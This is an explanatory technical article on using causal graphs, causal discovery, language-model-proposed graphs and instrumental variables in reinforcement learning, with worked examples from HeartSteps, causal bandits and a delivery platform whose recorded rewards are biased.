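The six coefficients in the first row are a level and a trend over the day for each of the three terms. The number of coefficients in the last row stays the same, so the agent can still learn that suggestions work better in the evening than in the morning. The reduction comes entirely from terms that predict the reward whether or not the app sends a suggestion now. The agent can estimate these terms from five observations a day instead of one.

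Pooling requires Gao and colleagues to assume that the steps after each decision have about the same effect on commitment, and that each suggestion has about the same effect on engagement. The graph has no arrows between the step counts, which makes it simpler to add up their effects, but the graph alone doesn't support this assumption because its arrows don't show how strong an effect is. Under the same graph, a walk after dinner could matter twice as much as a walk before work.

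In this regression, earlier steps help predict the day's commitment, which reduces noise in the other estimates. They do not affect the estimated advantage of sending a suggestion now, and the regression would need additional coefficients to use them as in the example of the ignored morning suggestion.

### Testing the algorithm on simulated users

Gao and colleagues built 42 simulated users, one for each person in their cleaned data from the second HeartSteps trial. For each person, they fitted a linear equation for every measured variable that has causes in the graph and used the leftover variation as noise. They then ran each algorithm for 252 days on all 42 users and repeated this 100 times.

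The people in the data had taken part for an average of 69 days before dropping out or finishing, so most of each simulated trial is extrapolation. The data also contained too few survey answers about commitment, so Gao and colleagues estimated each day's commitment from the next day's unprompted walking, using a model based on the graph. They also prevented suggestions from reducing the steps that followed, and those steps from reducing commitment. The simulated users therefore behave as the experts expected, so success with them is not evidence that the graph describes real people.

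The algorithm acts at random for the first week. After that, each day it draws a set of coefficients at random from those that are plausible given the data, and takes the actions that look best under them. Gao and colleagues compared it with four alternatives:

- an algorithm that chooses all five of the day's actions in the morning, which means comparing 32 combinations and estimating 99 coefficients;
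- an algorithm that treats each day as a separate problem and ignores effects on later days;
- Thompson sampling that maximises the steps in the next half hour, as in earlier HeartSteps studies;
- sending suggestions at random half the time.

They varied how much the suggestions helped and harmed. The effect size in the table is the difference in total reward between the best policy and never sending anything, divided by the standard deviation of the reward when the app sends nothing. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

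| Simulated users | Effect size | Result for the graph-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted to the data | 0.63 | Highest average, though Thompson sampling sometimes came close |
| Stronger benefit through walking | 0.78 | About the same as Thompson sampling and the single-day algorithm |
| Stronger harm through lost engagement | 0.38 | Highest average |
| Both stronger | 0.59 | Highest average |

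When suggestions were very beneficial, the best policy was to send one almost every time, and an algorithm could find that policy without accounting for later days. The graph-based algorithm had the largest advantage when suggestions harmed engagement more.

These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of the graph. The single-day algorithm used the same graph-based state, so the new algorithm must have beaten it by planning beyond the day or by pooling data across decision times. None of the alternatives had to select its state from the full history without a graph. The comparison of different states comes closer to measuring the graph's contribution. Step counts did help in that comparison, but Gao and colleagues had designed the simulated users so that step counts would matter.

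### Three ways of breaking the graph

Gao and colleagues then simulated users who violated the graph, without changing the algorithm's state or regression. The algorithm still outperformed the alternatives in all three cases.

| Arrow added to the simulated users | Effect size | Why the state still suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's commitment → engagement | 0.60 | The previous day's commitment is already in the state |
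| Each suggestion → commitment | 0.57 | Earlier suggestions are already in the state, and the current one is the action |
| Previous day's engagement and commitment → context | 0.58 | All of these variables are already in the state |

The algorithm is model-free, meaning it estimates the value of each action from experience without first predicting how engagement, steps or context will change. It uses the graph only to choose the state and simplify the regression. If a missing arrow starts from a variable already in the state, the regression can still account for its effect. A model-based agent that predicted engagement from the experts' graph would leave out the previous day's commitment, and this error would carry into its predictions for later days.

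The second case depended on the app not measuring people's reactions. If it had measured them, the graph would have allowed the agent to drop earlier suggestions from the state. The state would then have been incomplete if those suggestions had a direct effect on commitment.

This case also used weaker direct effects than the fitted model implied. When Gao and colleagues first added arrows from suggestions to commitment, the effect size was 1.43. They judged this scientifically implausible and divided the direct effects by five. The high figure is weak evidence that such effects exist in real users, because the model they used to estimate commitment already included the suggestions as inputs.

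None of the three cases required adding information to the agent's state. An arrow from the morning's context to commitment would be a harder test, because the state no longer includes that context by the afternoon. So would an illness that lasts several days, or viewing time that drops out of the engagement average after a week. The results show that the algorithm tolerates some wrong arrows, but they don't show that it would tolerate a state that lacks important information.

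### Why this does not carry over to old records

In every simulation, the algorithm chose the suggestions using recorded information, and none of the three cases added a hidden confounder between a suggestion and commitment. If a human coach had sent the suggestions, mostly to people who sounded discouraged in unrecorded phone calls, a model-free algorithm trained on the resulting data could estimate that suggestions reduce commitment, even with a state that was perfect for online learning.

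Records from the first HeartSteps trial avoid this problem because the app randomised its suggestions. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) describes 44 adults who used the app for 42 days, with five decisions a day, for at most 9,240 decisions. The app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 whenever the person was available, and never while they were driving or already walking. Because these probabilities are known, an analyst can use inverse propensity weighting without assuming anything about what a human decision maker knew.

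The new algorithm would make that kind of analysis harder because it does not directly produce the probability of sending each suggestion. It chooses coefficients at random, which makes its actions partly random, but Gao and colleagues say it remains an open question how to estimate the resulting probabilities. By contrast, the algorithm in the second and third trials chose its actions with explicit probabilities and kept those probabilities away from 0 and 1, partly so that researchers could learn from the data afterwards.

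### Has a deployed algorithm used a causal graph?

Gazi and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no real-world deployment of an online algorithm that explicitly used a causal graph to learn more efficiently. Two of them, Daiqi Gao and Susan Murphy, also worked on the HeartSteps graph, so they would probably have known of any such deployment in that project.

The algorithm in the second and third HeartSteps trials learned separately for each person. It was a contextual bandit whose reward combined the person's steps in the next half hour with an estimate of longer-term value from the first trial's data. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which introduced the algorithm, represents the burden of suggestions with a predefined "dosage variable". The designers therefore built in the causal assumption that suggestions can have delayed negative effects, but they did not derive the state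 from a graph.

The causal graph is part of the preparations for a fifth deployment, and researchers have already changed it. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the graph to one decision about suggestions a day. In this version, the agent can observe the person's commitment only by sending a survey, and surveys reduce engagement. The earlier graph included no such effect from the daily survey. In tests on the same 42 simulated users, neither sending a survey every day nor sending none was best in every condition. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) has since used this simpler model as a simulated environment for another algorithm.

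A newer HeartSteps trial is under way or recently finished. According to the registry details in PlainTrial's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial*, it began in May 2025, with a planned enrolment of 60 people with heart disease and an expected finish in March 2026. Its stated purpose, much like the first trial's, is to collect data for optimising the app. It is unclear whether this is the fifth deployment that Gazi and colleagues mention, and there is no sign that it uses the graph-based algorithm.

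Reinforcement learning itself has been used in much larger trials. A 2024 trial of personalised exercise notifications in the Fitbit app enrolled 13,463 people, according to the registry details in Tundra Space's *Evaluating PEARL*. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adaptive approach outperformed fixed behavioural rules, although keeping users over the long term remained difficult. This comparison shows that adapting to users can help, but it does not test whether a causal graph would make the adaptation faster.

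As of December 2026, no published trial is known to have overturned Gazi and colleagues' finding. An unreported one could exist, since registry entries don't have to describe the learning algorithm. Gazi and colleagues call a perfectly specified graph a strong assumption, especially when the users and the technology change between deployments. They want researchers to justify the assumptions, test how sensitive the results are to them, and show a measurable gain in learning speed before using such graphs. The HeartSteps work has begun to address the first two in simulation. Measuring the gain would require a trial that randomly assigned users to either the graph-based algorithm or a comparable one without a graph.

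## Can the graph be learned from data or obtained from experts and language models?

Human experts disagree about which arrows to draw and often run out of time to draw them, so researchers have tried to get the graph from data or a language model. An algorithm can learn part of a graph from recorded data alone, and an agent that experiments can often learn the rest. Both still need someone to choose the variables, and most methods assume there are no hidden confounders.

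### What observation alone can settle

Suppose a health app records each day whether a user slept well, was in a good mood and exercised. Each happens on half of all days. Sleep matches mood on 90% of days, exercise matches mood on 90% of days, and sleep and exercise are independent once mood is fixed. Three graphs fit these records equally well, but they disagree about what the app should do to increase exercise:

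| Graph | Exercise rate if the app ensures good sleep | Exercise rate if the app ensures a good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep → mood → exercise | 82% | 90% |
| Sleep ← mood → exercise | 50% | 90% |
| Sleep ← mood ← exercise | 50% | 50% |

More records would not help, because the two chains and the fork can all produce the same joint distribution of sleep, mood and exercise. The records do rule out the collider, sleep → mood ← exercise, which would make sleep and exercise independent until mood is fixed.

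More generally, two graphs without hidden confounders imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Graphs that match in this way form a Markov equivalence class.

Gillispie and Perlman (2013) counted these classes by computer in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*. Three variables allow 25 graphs in 11 classes. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs in 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, an average of only 3.7 graphs per class. About 7% of the ten-variable graphs are alone in their class, so enough data could identify them completely. At the other extreme, when arrows connect every pair of the ten variables, the class contains 10! = 3,628,800 graphs, one for each possible causal order.

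Even learning the class requires assumptions. The algorithm has to treat every independence in the data as a sign of a missing arrow, which is wrong if two effects cancel exactly. The assumption that no effects cancel this way is called faithfulness. Some algorithms can orient every arrow by also assuming something about the functions, for example that they are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. To justify that assumption, the analyst needs to know about the mechanisms instead of the arrows.

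Graphs are easier to learn in sequential problems because time order determines the direction of most arrows. If today's variables can affect only tomorrow's, the algorithm just has to find out which arrows exist. The direction of an arrow is still ambiguous when the data do not show which variable changed first, as in the health app's daily records.

### How experiments orient the remaining arrows

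Randomising a variable removes the arrows into it, so if a neighbouring variable responds, the arrow between them points to the neighbour. *Active Learning of Causal Structures with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amirinezhad, Salehkaleybar and Hashemi, 2020) assumes that one such experiment reveals the direction of every arrow that touches the randomised variable. Christopher Meek's rules then orient further arrows by elimination, since the finished graph cannot contain a loop, or a collider that the records ruled out.

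In the health app, randomising mood distinguishes all three graphs at once, but randomising sleep may not. If mood responds to the change in sleep, the arrow runs from sleep to mood, and the other arrow must run from mood to exercise because the records ruled out the collider. If mood does not respond, the arrow runs from mood to sleep, but the arrow between mood and exercise could still point either way.

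The choice of experiment therefore matters, especially when experiments are expensive. Amirinezhad and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to choose experiments, rewarding it for each newly oriented arrow. The agent performed about as well as earlier methods and needed up to 757 times less computing time.

An experiment can also set too many variables. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, prove that a set of experiments is sufficient if, for every arrow, at least one experiment sets exactly one of the two variables that the arrow connects. If an app always set both sleep and mood, its experiments could not show whether either affects the other.

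### An agent that learns the graph as it acts

*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines these experiments with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agent manages a simulated communication network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm. One fault can set off a cascade of alarms, and the fastest way to clear them is to fix the first one. Each of the agent's 900 actions targets one type of alarm on one device. The reward is higher when more alarms disappear and lower later in the episode.

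The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It finds the active alarms that come earliest in its current graph and rules out actions on the others. If alarm A triggers B and B triggers C, and only B and C are active, the best candidate is B.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm chooses among the remaining actions, and the agent stores the result.
3. For each pair of variables, the agent compares what happened to the second after it acted on the first with a model's prediction of what would have happened otherwise. An average difference other than zero means that the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second.
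4. It deletes arrows for as long as this improves a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra arrows. This step removes arrows that only duplicate an indirect effect.

Cai and colleagues measured the graph's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of learned arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that the agent found. A graph learned from 2,000 observations scored 0.64, and a random graph scored 0.19. Starting from either graph, the agent reached about 0.84, with about 15% of its arrows false and 17% of the real ones missing. The agent also cleared the alarms in fewer steps than the same algorithms without a graph. An imperfect graph was good enough because the agent used only the order of the alarms and kept several candidates.

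The paper also bounds the reward lost by using an imperfect graph, but the bound is too loose to be useful. It equals R/(1 − γ)² times the number of actions that either the true graph or the learned one allows, where R is the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.9, that is at least 100R. But if every reward lies between −R and R, the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20R. The evidence for the method is therefore the simulation, which covers one task and four random seeds.

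Cai and colleagues assume there are no hidden confounders. An unrecorded power cut that set off two alarms would violate this assumption and could distort both the prediction in step 3 and the score in step 4, because each depends on a model fitted to the recorded variables. They also had to build their own simulator because public benchmarks do not let an agent set state variables directly.

### Acting well with part of the graph, or none

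An agent may not need the whole graph to get a high reward. In *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits*, Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2024) study a bandit whose graph is unknown and may include hidden confounders. They ask how much of the graph the agent must learn before it can list every set of variables that might be worth setting.

The agent can ignore any variable that has no direct or indirect effect on the reward. Among the other variables, it needs to know the arrows and some of the hidden confounders, including every one that affects both the reward and one of the reward's direct or indirect causes. In the clinic with two order forms, an agent that missed the confounder between drug and recovery would test only the two drugs and never try fixing which form is used, which is the best option. Its regret would grow in proportion to the number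 of patients.

Other hidden confounders matter only in some graphs. Elahi and colleagues give a three-variable example in which the true graph leaves five sets of variables worth considering, including the empty set. Missing a confounder between the second variable and the reward reduces the five sets to three, but missing one between the first and third variables doesn't change them. If the reward has ten direct and indirect causes, the agent must test 10 to 55 pairs for hidden confounders, depending on the graph.

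To test a pair of variables, the agent compares what happens when it observes one variable at a given value with what happens when it sets that value, while holding the other direct causes of both variables fixed. A gap like the one between 44% and 60% in the frailty example reveals a hidden cause. After these tests, the agent runs a standard bandit algorithm on the remaining actions. Without the tests, it would have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 actions for ten binary variables.

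The tests require a lot of data. Elahi and colleagues assume a minimum size for every real effect, which they set at one percentage point in their simulations. At that size, their formula requires more than 80,000 trials for each value of each variable. Testing for hidden confounders requires more than three million trials in a single setting, because the agent has to wait for rare values to occur naturally. The simulated runs lasted on the order of 10⁸ rounds, whereas a HeartSteps user faces 1,260 decisions. If every real effect were at least ten percentage points, the tests would need about a hundredth as many trials.

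*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* shows that learning the graph can conflict with earning reward. In a simple version of its argument, four switches are off by default, and the agent can turn on two at a time. Turning on switches 1 and 2 also turns on the other two and earns a reward of 1, while every other choice earns nothing. Choosing the winning pair doesn't show which switches produce the reward, because all four are on. To find out, the agent would have to try other pairs and earn nothing. The paper proves that in problems like this, if an agent identifies the causes as quickly as it would by testing every choice equally often, its regret must be proportional to the number of rounds.

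The alternative is to pick some actions at random and run a standard bandit algorithm on those. Suppose there are eight variables with three values each, only one variable affects the reward, and the agent sets three variables at a time. There are 1,512 such actions, but at least one in eight is optimal, because an action only has to set the right variable to the right value. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm picks about 37 actions, and the probability that they include an optimal one is over 99%. In simulations of this problem, a version that also learned from the variables it didn't set had less than a twentieth of the regret of either a standard algorithm run on all the actions or a method that first looked for the reward's causes.

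This shortcut needs no arrows, but it assumes there are no hidden confounders. Under that assumption, setting extra variables never rules out the best result, whereas it does in Lee and Bareinboim's clinic. The conflict between learning and earning reward is also weaker when variables change naturally, because the agent can learn what matters while taking the best action.

### Learned causal world models

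A world model predicts what will follow each action, so an agent can plan before it acts. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested whether learning a causal graph improves such a model, using seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. On half of the 10,000 training steps, the simulator set one variable at random. The planner then had to choose actions that would not push a particular variable past a safety limit over the next three steps.

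The model recovered all the arrows in every run with ten variables and added no false ones. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the 56 to 66 arrows. The table shows excess safety violations in the ten-variable systems, on a scale where a planner that knows the true equations scores 0 and a planner that predicts no change scores 1.

| World model | Actions that set one variable | Actions that set two variables, never seen in training |
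|---|---|---|
| True graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Graph learned over the recorded variables | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Best model without a graph | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Graph learned over factors that the model chose itself | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The learned graph was almost as useful as the true one. Its advantage over models without a graph was within the noise for familiar actions. The advantage was clearer for new combinations, whose effects the model could work out from what it had learned about each variable separately.

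In the last row, the model also had to learn its own variables, so an action on a recorded variable no longer matched an action on one of the model's factors. When Madapathi specified for the planner which recorded variables each action sets, this model did about as well as the models without a graph. Madapathi also withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold, because that model had learned a graph with no arrows.

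Some environments need more than one graph. Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so the arrow from pushing to opening exists only in some states. Zhao and colleagues built an agent that learns several graphs and when each applies. It receives extra reward for exploring states where the arrows are uncertain, and it checks arrows by intervening. In one simulated task with two noisy variables, it predicted unfamiliar states with 63% accuracy, compared with 58% for the best alternative. The standard deviations were 14 and 10 points, so this is weak evidence that the agent predicts better. Without the intervention step, accuracy was 48%, but the step made no difference in some other versions of the task.

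Camera images are harder because they do not come with a list of variables. In *Causal Process Models*, Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) train a model to learn from images which objects, such as billiard balls, are interacting at each moment. It predicts motion better than models that connect every object to every other. The model relies on built-in assumptions that objects interact in pairs and that a force affects only the objects that produced it. These assumptions are reasonable for billiards, but choosing them required prior knowledge of how the balls interact.

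### Graphs proposed by language models

Language models are trained on much of what experts have written, so they can propose arrows without data from the problem. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Crafter, a simple survival game with 22 achievements. A small language model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, is given a text description of the game and lists causal relations. It might propose arrows from tree to wood and from wood to a wooden pickaxe, along with a less plausible one from tree to stone.

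The agent then checks the proposals by experiment. To test the arrow from tree to wood, Chen and colleagues place trees around the agent in a separate copy of the game, have it chop one, and see whether its supply of wood changes. A language model uses the corrected graph to suggest goals, and a reinforcement learning agent learns to reach them.

| Method, after one million steps | Score |
|---|---|
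| Full method | 18.9% |
| Without the causal graph | 14.9% |
| With the graph but without checking it | 14.7% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 15.6% |

The unchecked graph was therefore no help. The scores measure success in the game, not how many arrows were wrong. The formula that Chen and colleagues print for the check is also incorrect. It treats a variable as having no effect if setting it and observing it give the same prediction, but that comparison tests for a hidden confounder. If trees yield wood and nothing confounds the two, the predictions agree even though the effect is real. Their worked example does test for an effect, because it looks for a change in the supply of wood.

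Other studies measure directly whether the arrows are correct. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model was right about whether an arrow exists roughly 70% of the time, averaged over several benchmark graphs, and right about its direction roughly 90% of the time. On two of the graphs, it was right about existence only 52% and 44% of the time. The model is therefore weaker on the harder question in sequential problems, which is which arrows are missing, since time order already supplies most directions. At 70% accuracy, a model that judged the 121 possible arrows in the ten-variable problem would get about 36 wrong.

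Benchmark scores may also be too high, because the graphs are public and a model may have seen them in training. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) makes this its first research question. Language models also make errors in formal reasoning. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a language model had to write out the graph that represents an equivalence class. It produced a valid one for 77% of the problems in one run and 81% in another.

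When there is no known graph for comparison, researchers can still check whether a model's causal statements are compatible with one another. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) found that some language models did well on this test only because they claimed that almost everything was connected. That claim is compatible with nearly any data and gives an agent very little information.

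For medical questions, an expert's graph is still the standard of comparison. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) scores its results against an obstetrician's graph. It mainly measures whether a proposed graph leads to the right adjustment variables, because simply counting wrong arrows gives a harmless error the same weight as one that changes the estimated effect.

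Newer agents revise their graphs as evidence arrives. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a language model drafts a graph from a supplied description of a Minecraft game and updates it after each episode. In *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026), an agent keeps causal hypotheses from one task to the next and adjusts its confidence in each as evidence accumulates. It also relies on rules about time order and about which links a graph must or must not contain. On 24 forecasting questions about real events, its accuracy was 28.6%, compared with 21.3% for a baseline agent, but better forecasts are only indirect evidence that the graph's arrows are right.

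### What each method still takes as given

If learning removed the need for domain knowledge, these methods would work on raw data from an unfamiliar problem. Each of them starts with considerably more than that:

| Method | What it learns | What someone must supply or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Arrows between alarms | The list of alarms, actions that each set one variable, and no hidden confounders |
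| Elahi and colleagues | The arrows and hidden confounders that matter for the reward | The variables, freedom to set any combination of them, a minimum effect size, and hidden factors that each affect exactly two variables |
| *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* | A good action, without the graph | The variables, freedom to set several at once, and no hidden confounders |
| Madapathi | Arrows from one step to the next | The variables, which of them each action sets, and random trials |
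| Zhao and colleagues | Several graphs, and when each applies | The state variables and the ability to set them |
| Chen and colleagues | Which things in a game lead to which others | A text description of the game and a separate copy for experiments |

The ability to set state variables is the hardest of these to provide outside a simulator. HeartSteps can randomise its suggestions, but it cannot set a person's engagement or commitment. Randomising suggestions would show whether they affect each variable, but not whether engagement directly affects commitment or whether an unrecorded illness lowers both. The designers would still need expert judgement about those arrows, or assumptions strong enough to replace it.

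An analyst who has only old records cannot run the test that Elahi and colleagues use for hidden confounders, because it requires setting a variable as well as observing it. Someone would still have to make the 11 judgements about hidden causes needed to evaluate a policy in the ten-variable problem. A language model could suggest what the doctors might have noticed about their patients, but its accuracy on the arrows in benchmark graphs is little evidence of how well it would identify causes that nobody recorded.

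## How can an instrument recover the effect of actions without the full graph?

An instrument is a variable that shifts an action for reasons unrelated to the hidden causes behind the data. With one, an analyst who has only old records may still be able to estimate the action's effect without identifying those causes or drawing much of the rest of the graph.

### Fuel costs and ticket prices

Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with airline tickets. Airlines charge more when they expect high demand, for example around holidays and conferences, and high demand also raises sales. An analyst could never list every conference. Airlines also charge more when fuel is expensive, and their fuel costs should affect passengers' decisions only through the ticket price.

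Suppose the following four situations are equally common, and the analyst can see everything except demand:

| | Ticket price | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap fuel, low demand | $200 | 100 |
| Cheap fuel, high demand | $260 | 180 |
| Expensive fuel, low demand | $220 | 60 |
| Expensive fuel, high demand | $280 | 140 |

At either level of demand, raising the price by $20 reduces sales by 40, or two per dollar. Yet a straight line fitted to all four points slopes upwards by one sale per dollar, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly advise the airline to raise prices to sell more tickets.

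Two-stage least squares corrects this with two ordinary regressions:

1. Regress price on fuel cost. The average price is $230 when fuel is cheap and $250 when it is expensive, so the regression predicts one of these two prices for every record.
2. Regress sales on the predicted price. Average sales are 140 at a predicted price of $230 and 100 at $250, which gives −40/20, or two lost sales per dollar.

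The method works because the predicted price changes only with the price of fuel. High demand is equally common whether fuel is cheap or expensive, so it cancels out of the comparison.

The graph is fuel → price → sales, with a two-headed arrow between price and sales, as in the clinic with two order forms. The analyst doesn't have to explain what the two-headed arrow stands for, but does have to defend the assumption that fuel and sales have no other connection. Wu and colleagues call this exclusion restriction untestable. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar in price has the same effect on sales, because two fuel costs give only one slope.

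Instruments are almost as old as causal graphs. The economist Philip Wright, father of Sewall Wright, who drew the first causal diagrams, introduced them in a 1928 book on tariffs. According to Wu and colleagues, Sewall may have co-authored that work.

### A bias that feeds on itself

The airline's analyst studies a fixed set of records, whereas Li and colleagues consider an agent that analyses its data, changes its policy and so produces the next round of data. As Schulte and Poupart argued, an agent that chooses its own actions can normally trust what it learns from them. Here, the agent sees the state and chooses the action, but the reward it records is wrong.

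One of their examples is a delivery platform that sets performance targets for its riders. Let S be the level of demand and A how demanding the target is. The true reward is

r(S, A) = θ⋆SA − ½A²

where ½A² is a known cost and θ⋆ is an unknown number that measures how much revenue demanding targets bring in. Riders may meet a tight target by breaking traffic rules, and the platform doesn't record the harm. Its recorded reward is therefore too high, by βA² on average.

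If targets have no effect on later demand, the best policy is A = θ⋆S. The platform doesn't know θ⋆, so it starts with some other multiple, A = θS. To estimate θ⋆, it adds the known cost back to the recorded reward and regresses the result on SA. Under this policy A² equals θ × SA, so the error βA² equals βθ × SA. It is exactly proportional to the variable in the regression, which cannot separate it from real revenue. The estimate is

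θ⋆ + βθ

The platform then adopts this estimate as its new policy, collects more data and estimates again. With θ⋆ = 0.25 and β = 0.5, a platform that started with the correct policy would move from 0.25 to 0.375, then to 0.4375 and 0.469, and eventually settle at 0.5. In general, if β is between −1 and 1, the process settles where the estimate equals the policy that produced it, at θ⋆/(1 − β). Li and colleagues call the resulting error reinforcement bias. Here it is 0.25, twice the error in the first estimate.

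The records hide the damage. Substituting A = θS into the reward gives:

| | Policy θ | True reward | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.25 | 0.031 × S² | 0.063 × S² |
| Policy the platform settles on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 × S² |

Recorded profit doubles while the true profit falls to nothing.

An error that depends on the state can do this too. Suppose the platform overstates its reward by βS², so the error is largest when demand is high. The estimate under policy θ is then θ⋆ + β/θ. With the same numbers, the platform settles at about 0.84, a bias of 0.59.

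The bias also grows if actions affect future states. Li and colleagues let the next state equal 0.3S + c₂A plus noise, with a discount factor of 0.95. An early version of the paper tells the story with advertising in place of delivery targets, but the model and the figures are the same:

| Size of the reward error, β | Bias when c₂ = 0 | Bias when c₂ = 0.3 | Bias when c₂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
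| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 0.107 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.362 |

When larger actions also raise future demand, the agent has another reason to choose them, and larger actions bring larger errors. The effect is small unless both β and c₂ are large.

### Changing the direction of the update

The platform has one unknown number to learn. In a larger problem, an agent can approximate the Q-function as a weighted sum of features,

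Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ

where φ(s, a) is a list of features, such as 1, s, a, sa, s² and a², and θ is now a list of weights. Q-learning, one of the standard reinforcement learning algorithms, adjusts the weights after every step. It first calculates

δ = R + γ max over a′ of φ(S′, a′)ᵀθ − φ(S, A)ᵀθ

This is the gap between what the action turned out to be worth, judging by the reward and the next state, and what the current weights predicted. The algorithm then updates

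θ ← θ + α δ φ(S, A)

where α is a small step size. If δ is positive, the update raises the weights on whichever features were large.

The weights stop drifting when the updates average out to zero:

E[δ φ(S, A)] = 0

This is the moment condition that Q-learning solves. If the rewards are correct and the features can represent the true Q-function, the true weights satisfy it, because δ then averages zero for every state and action. But if the recorded reward is r + ε, the average update at the true weights is E[ε φ(S, A)]. An error that varies with the action makes this nonzero, so Q-learning moves away from the true weights even if it starts there.

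IV-Q-learning, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, keeps δ as it is and replaces the features that multiply it:

θ ← θ + α δ ΓZ

Γ ← Γ + α′ (φ(S, A) − ΓZ) Zᵀ

Z is a list of instruments, α′ is another step size, and Γ is a learned matrix that predicts the features from the instruments. ΓZ is therefore the part of the features that varies with the instruments, like the predicted ticket price. The updates to Γ and θ are the first and second stages of two-stage least squares, carried out one observation at a time.

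The moment condition becomes E[δ ΓZ] = 0. The reward error now enters only through E[εZ], which is zero if the instruments are valid. The agent needs at least as many instruments as features, but a feature that is unrelated to the error can serve as its own instrument. If every feature is unrelated to the error, Z equals φ and the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning.

Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the weights converge to their true values, and they derive confidence intervals for the weights and for the best action in a given state. With suitable step sizes, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, as in ordinary statistics. The intervals are wider when each step closely resembles the one before, which helps explain why long-term strategies are hard to learn.

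### Why more exploration does not help

Reinforcement learning agents routinely try actions that look inferior, in case their estimates are wrong. On the delivery platform this would make matters worse. With β = 0.5, the average recorded reward is

θ⋆SA − ½A² + ½A² = θ⋆SA

so the cost of demanding targets disappears from the data. An agent that tried every target at every level of demand would learn this formula perfectly, and would conclude that the best target is the highest one available.

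Exploration removes uncertainty about the recorded reward, which is the wrong quantity. Li and colleagues describe the use of an instrument as "causal exploration". The agent still needs variation in its data, but that variation must not affect the error in the recorded reward.

### How can an instrument move the action but not the error?

This requirement looks impossible to meet on the delivery platform. Suppose the platform tosses a coin to set the target at either 0.2 or 0.4. The toss is random and changes the action, but it is not a valid instrument because it also changes the error, from 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 to 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08.

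The airline did not have this difficulty, because hidden demand, which affected both price and sales, did not change when the airline raised the price because of fuel costs. On the delivery platform, the action itself produces the error. The error is still βA² after the platform changes its policy, which is why the bias compounds. An instrument for the action can remove an association due to a common cause, but not an error that the action creates, since anything that changes the action also changes the error.

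An early version of the paper avoids the problem by using random shifts in the state. Suppose the platform sets its targets at random, so that a target of 0.4 sometimes falls in a quiet period (S = 1) and sometimes in a busy one (S = 2). After the platform adds back the known cost, its records for that target average 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18 in quiet periods and 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 in busy ones. The error of 0.08 is the same in both, so subtracting removes it and leaves 0.1. This difference equals θ⋆ × 0.4, which gives the correct θ⋆ of 0.25. The instrument is demand, and it works because the revenue term SA depends on demand while the error doesn't. The targets have to be random, since under A = θS a busy period would also bring a higher target and a larger error.

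Li and colleagues simulated this design with an agent that acted at random 30% of the time and otherwise set its action to half the state. With a reward error of 0.7A² and 50,000 rounds, ordinary regression overestimated the effect by 0.325 on average over 1,000 runs. The version with the instrument was off by less than 0.004, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 91.7% of runs. (The formula they print for the instrument uses demand in the rounds when the agent did not act at random. In those rounds the error rises with demand, so the formula appears to have the two kinds of round the wrong way round.)

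In the simulations of IV-Q-learning, the agent instead uses part of the action as its instrument. The action is the sum of two independent parts, A = A₁ + A₂. The true reward depends on the total, but the error depends only on A₂, so A₁ can serve as the instrument. In the delivery story, a platform might speed up deliveries both by giving riders closer orders and by pressuring them. If only pressure leads to traffic violations, random changes in how the platform assigns orders would reveal the true value of faster delivery.

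This satisfies the requirement by construction. The requirement would not be met if the error were βA², because (A₁ + A₂)² includes A₁. The simulations therefore show that the algorithm works when part of the action is free of error, but not that it could repair the platform in the original derivation, where no part of the action is free of error.

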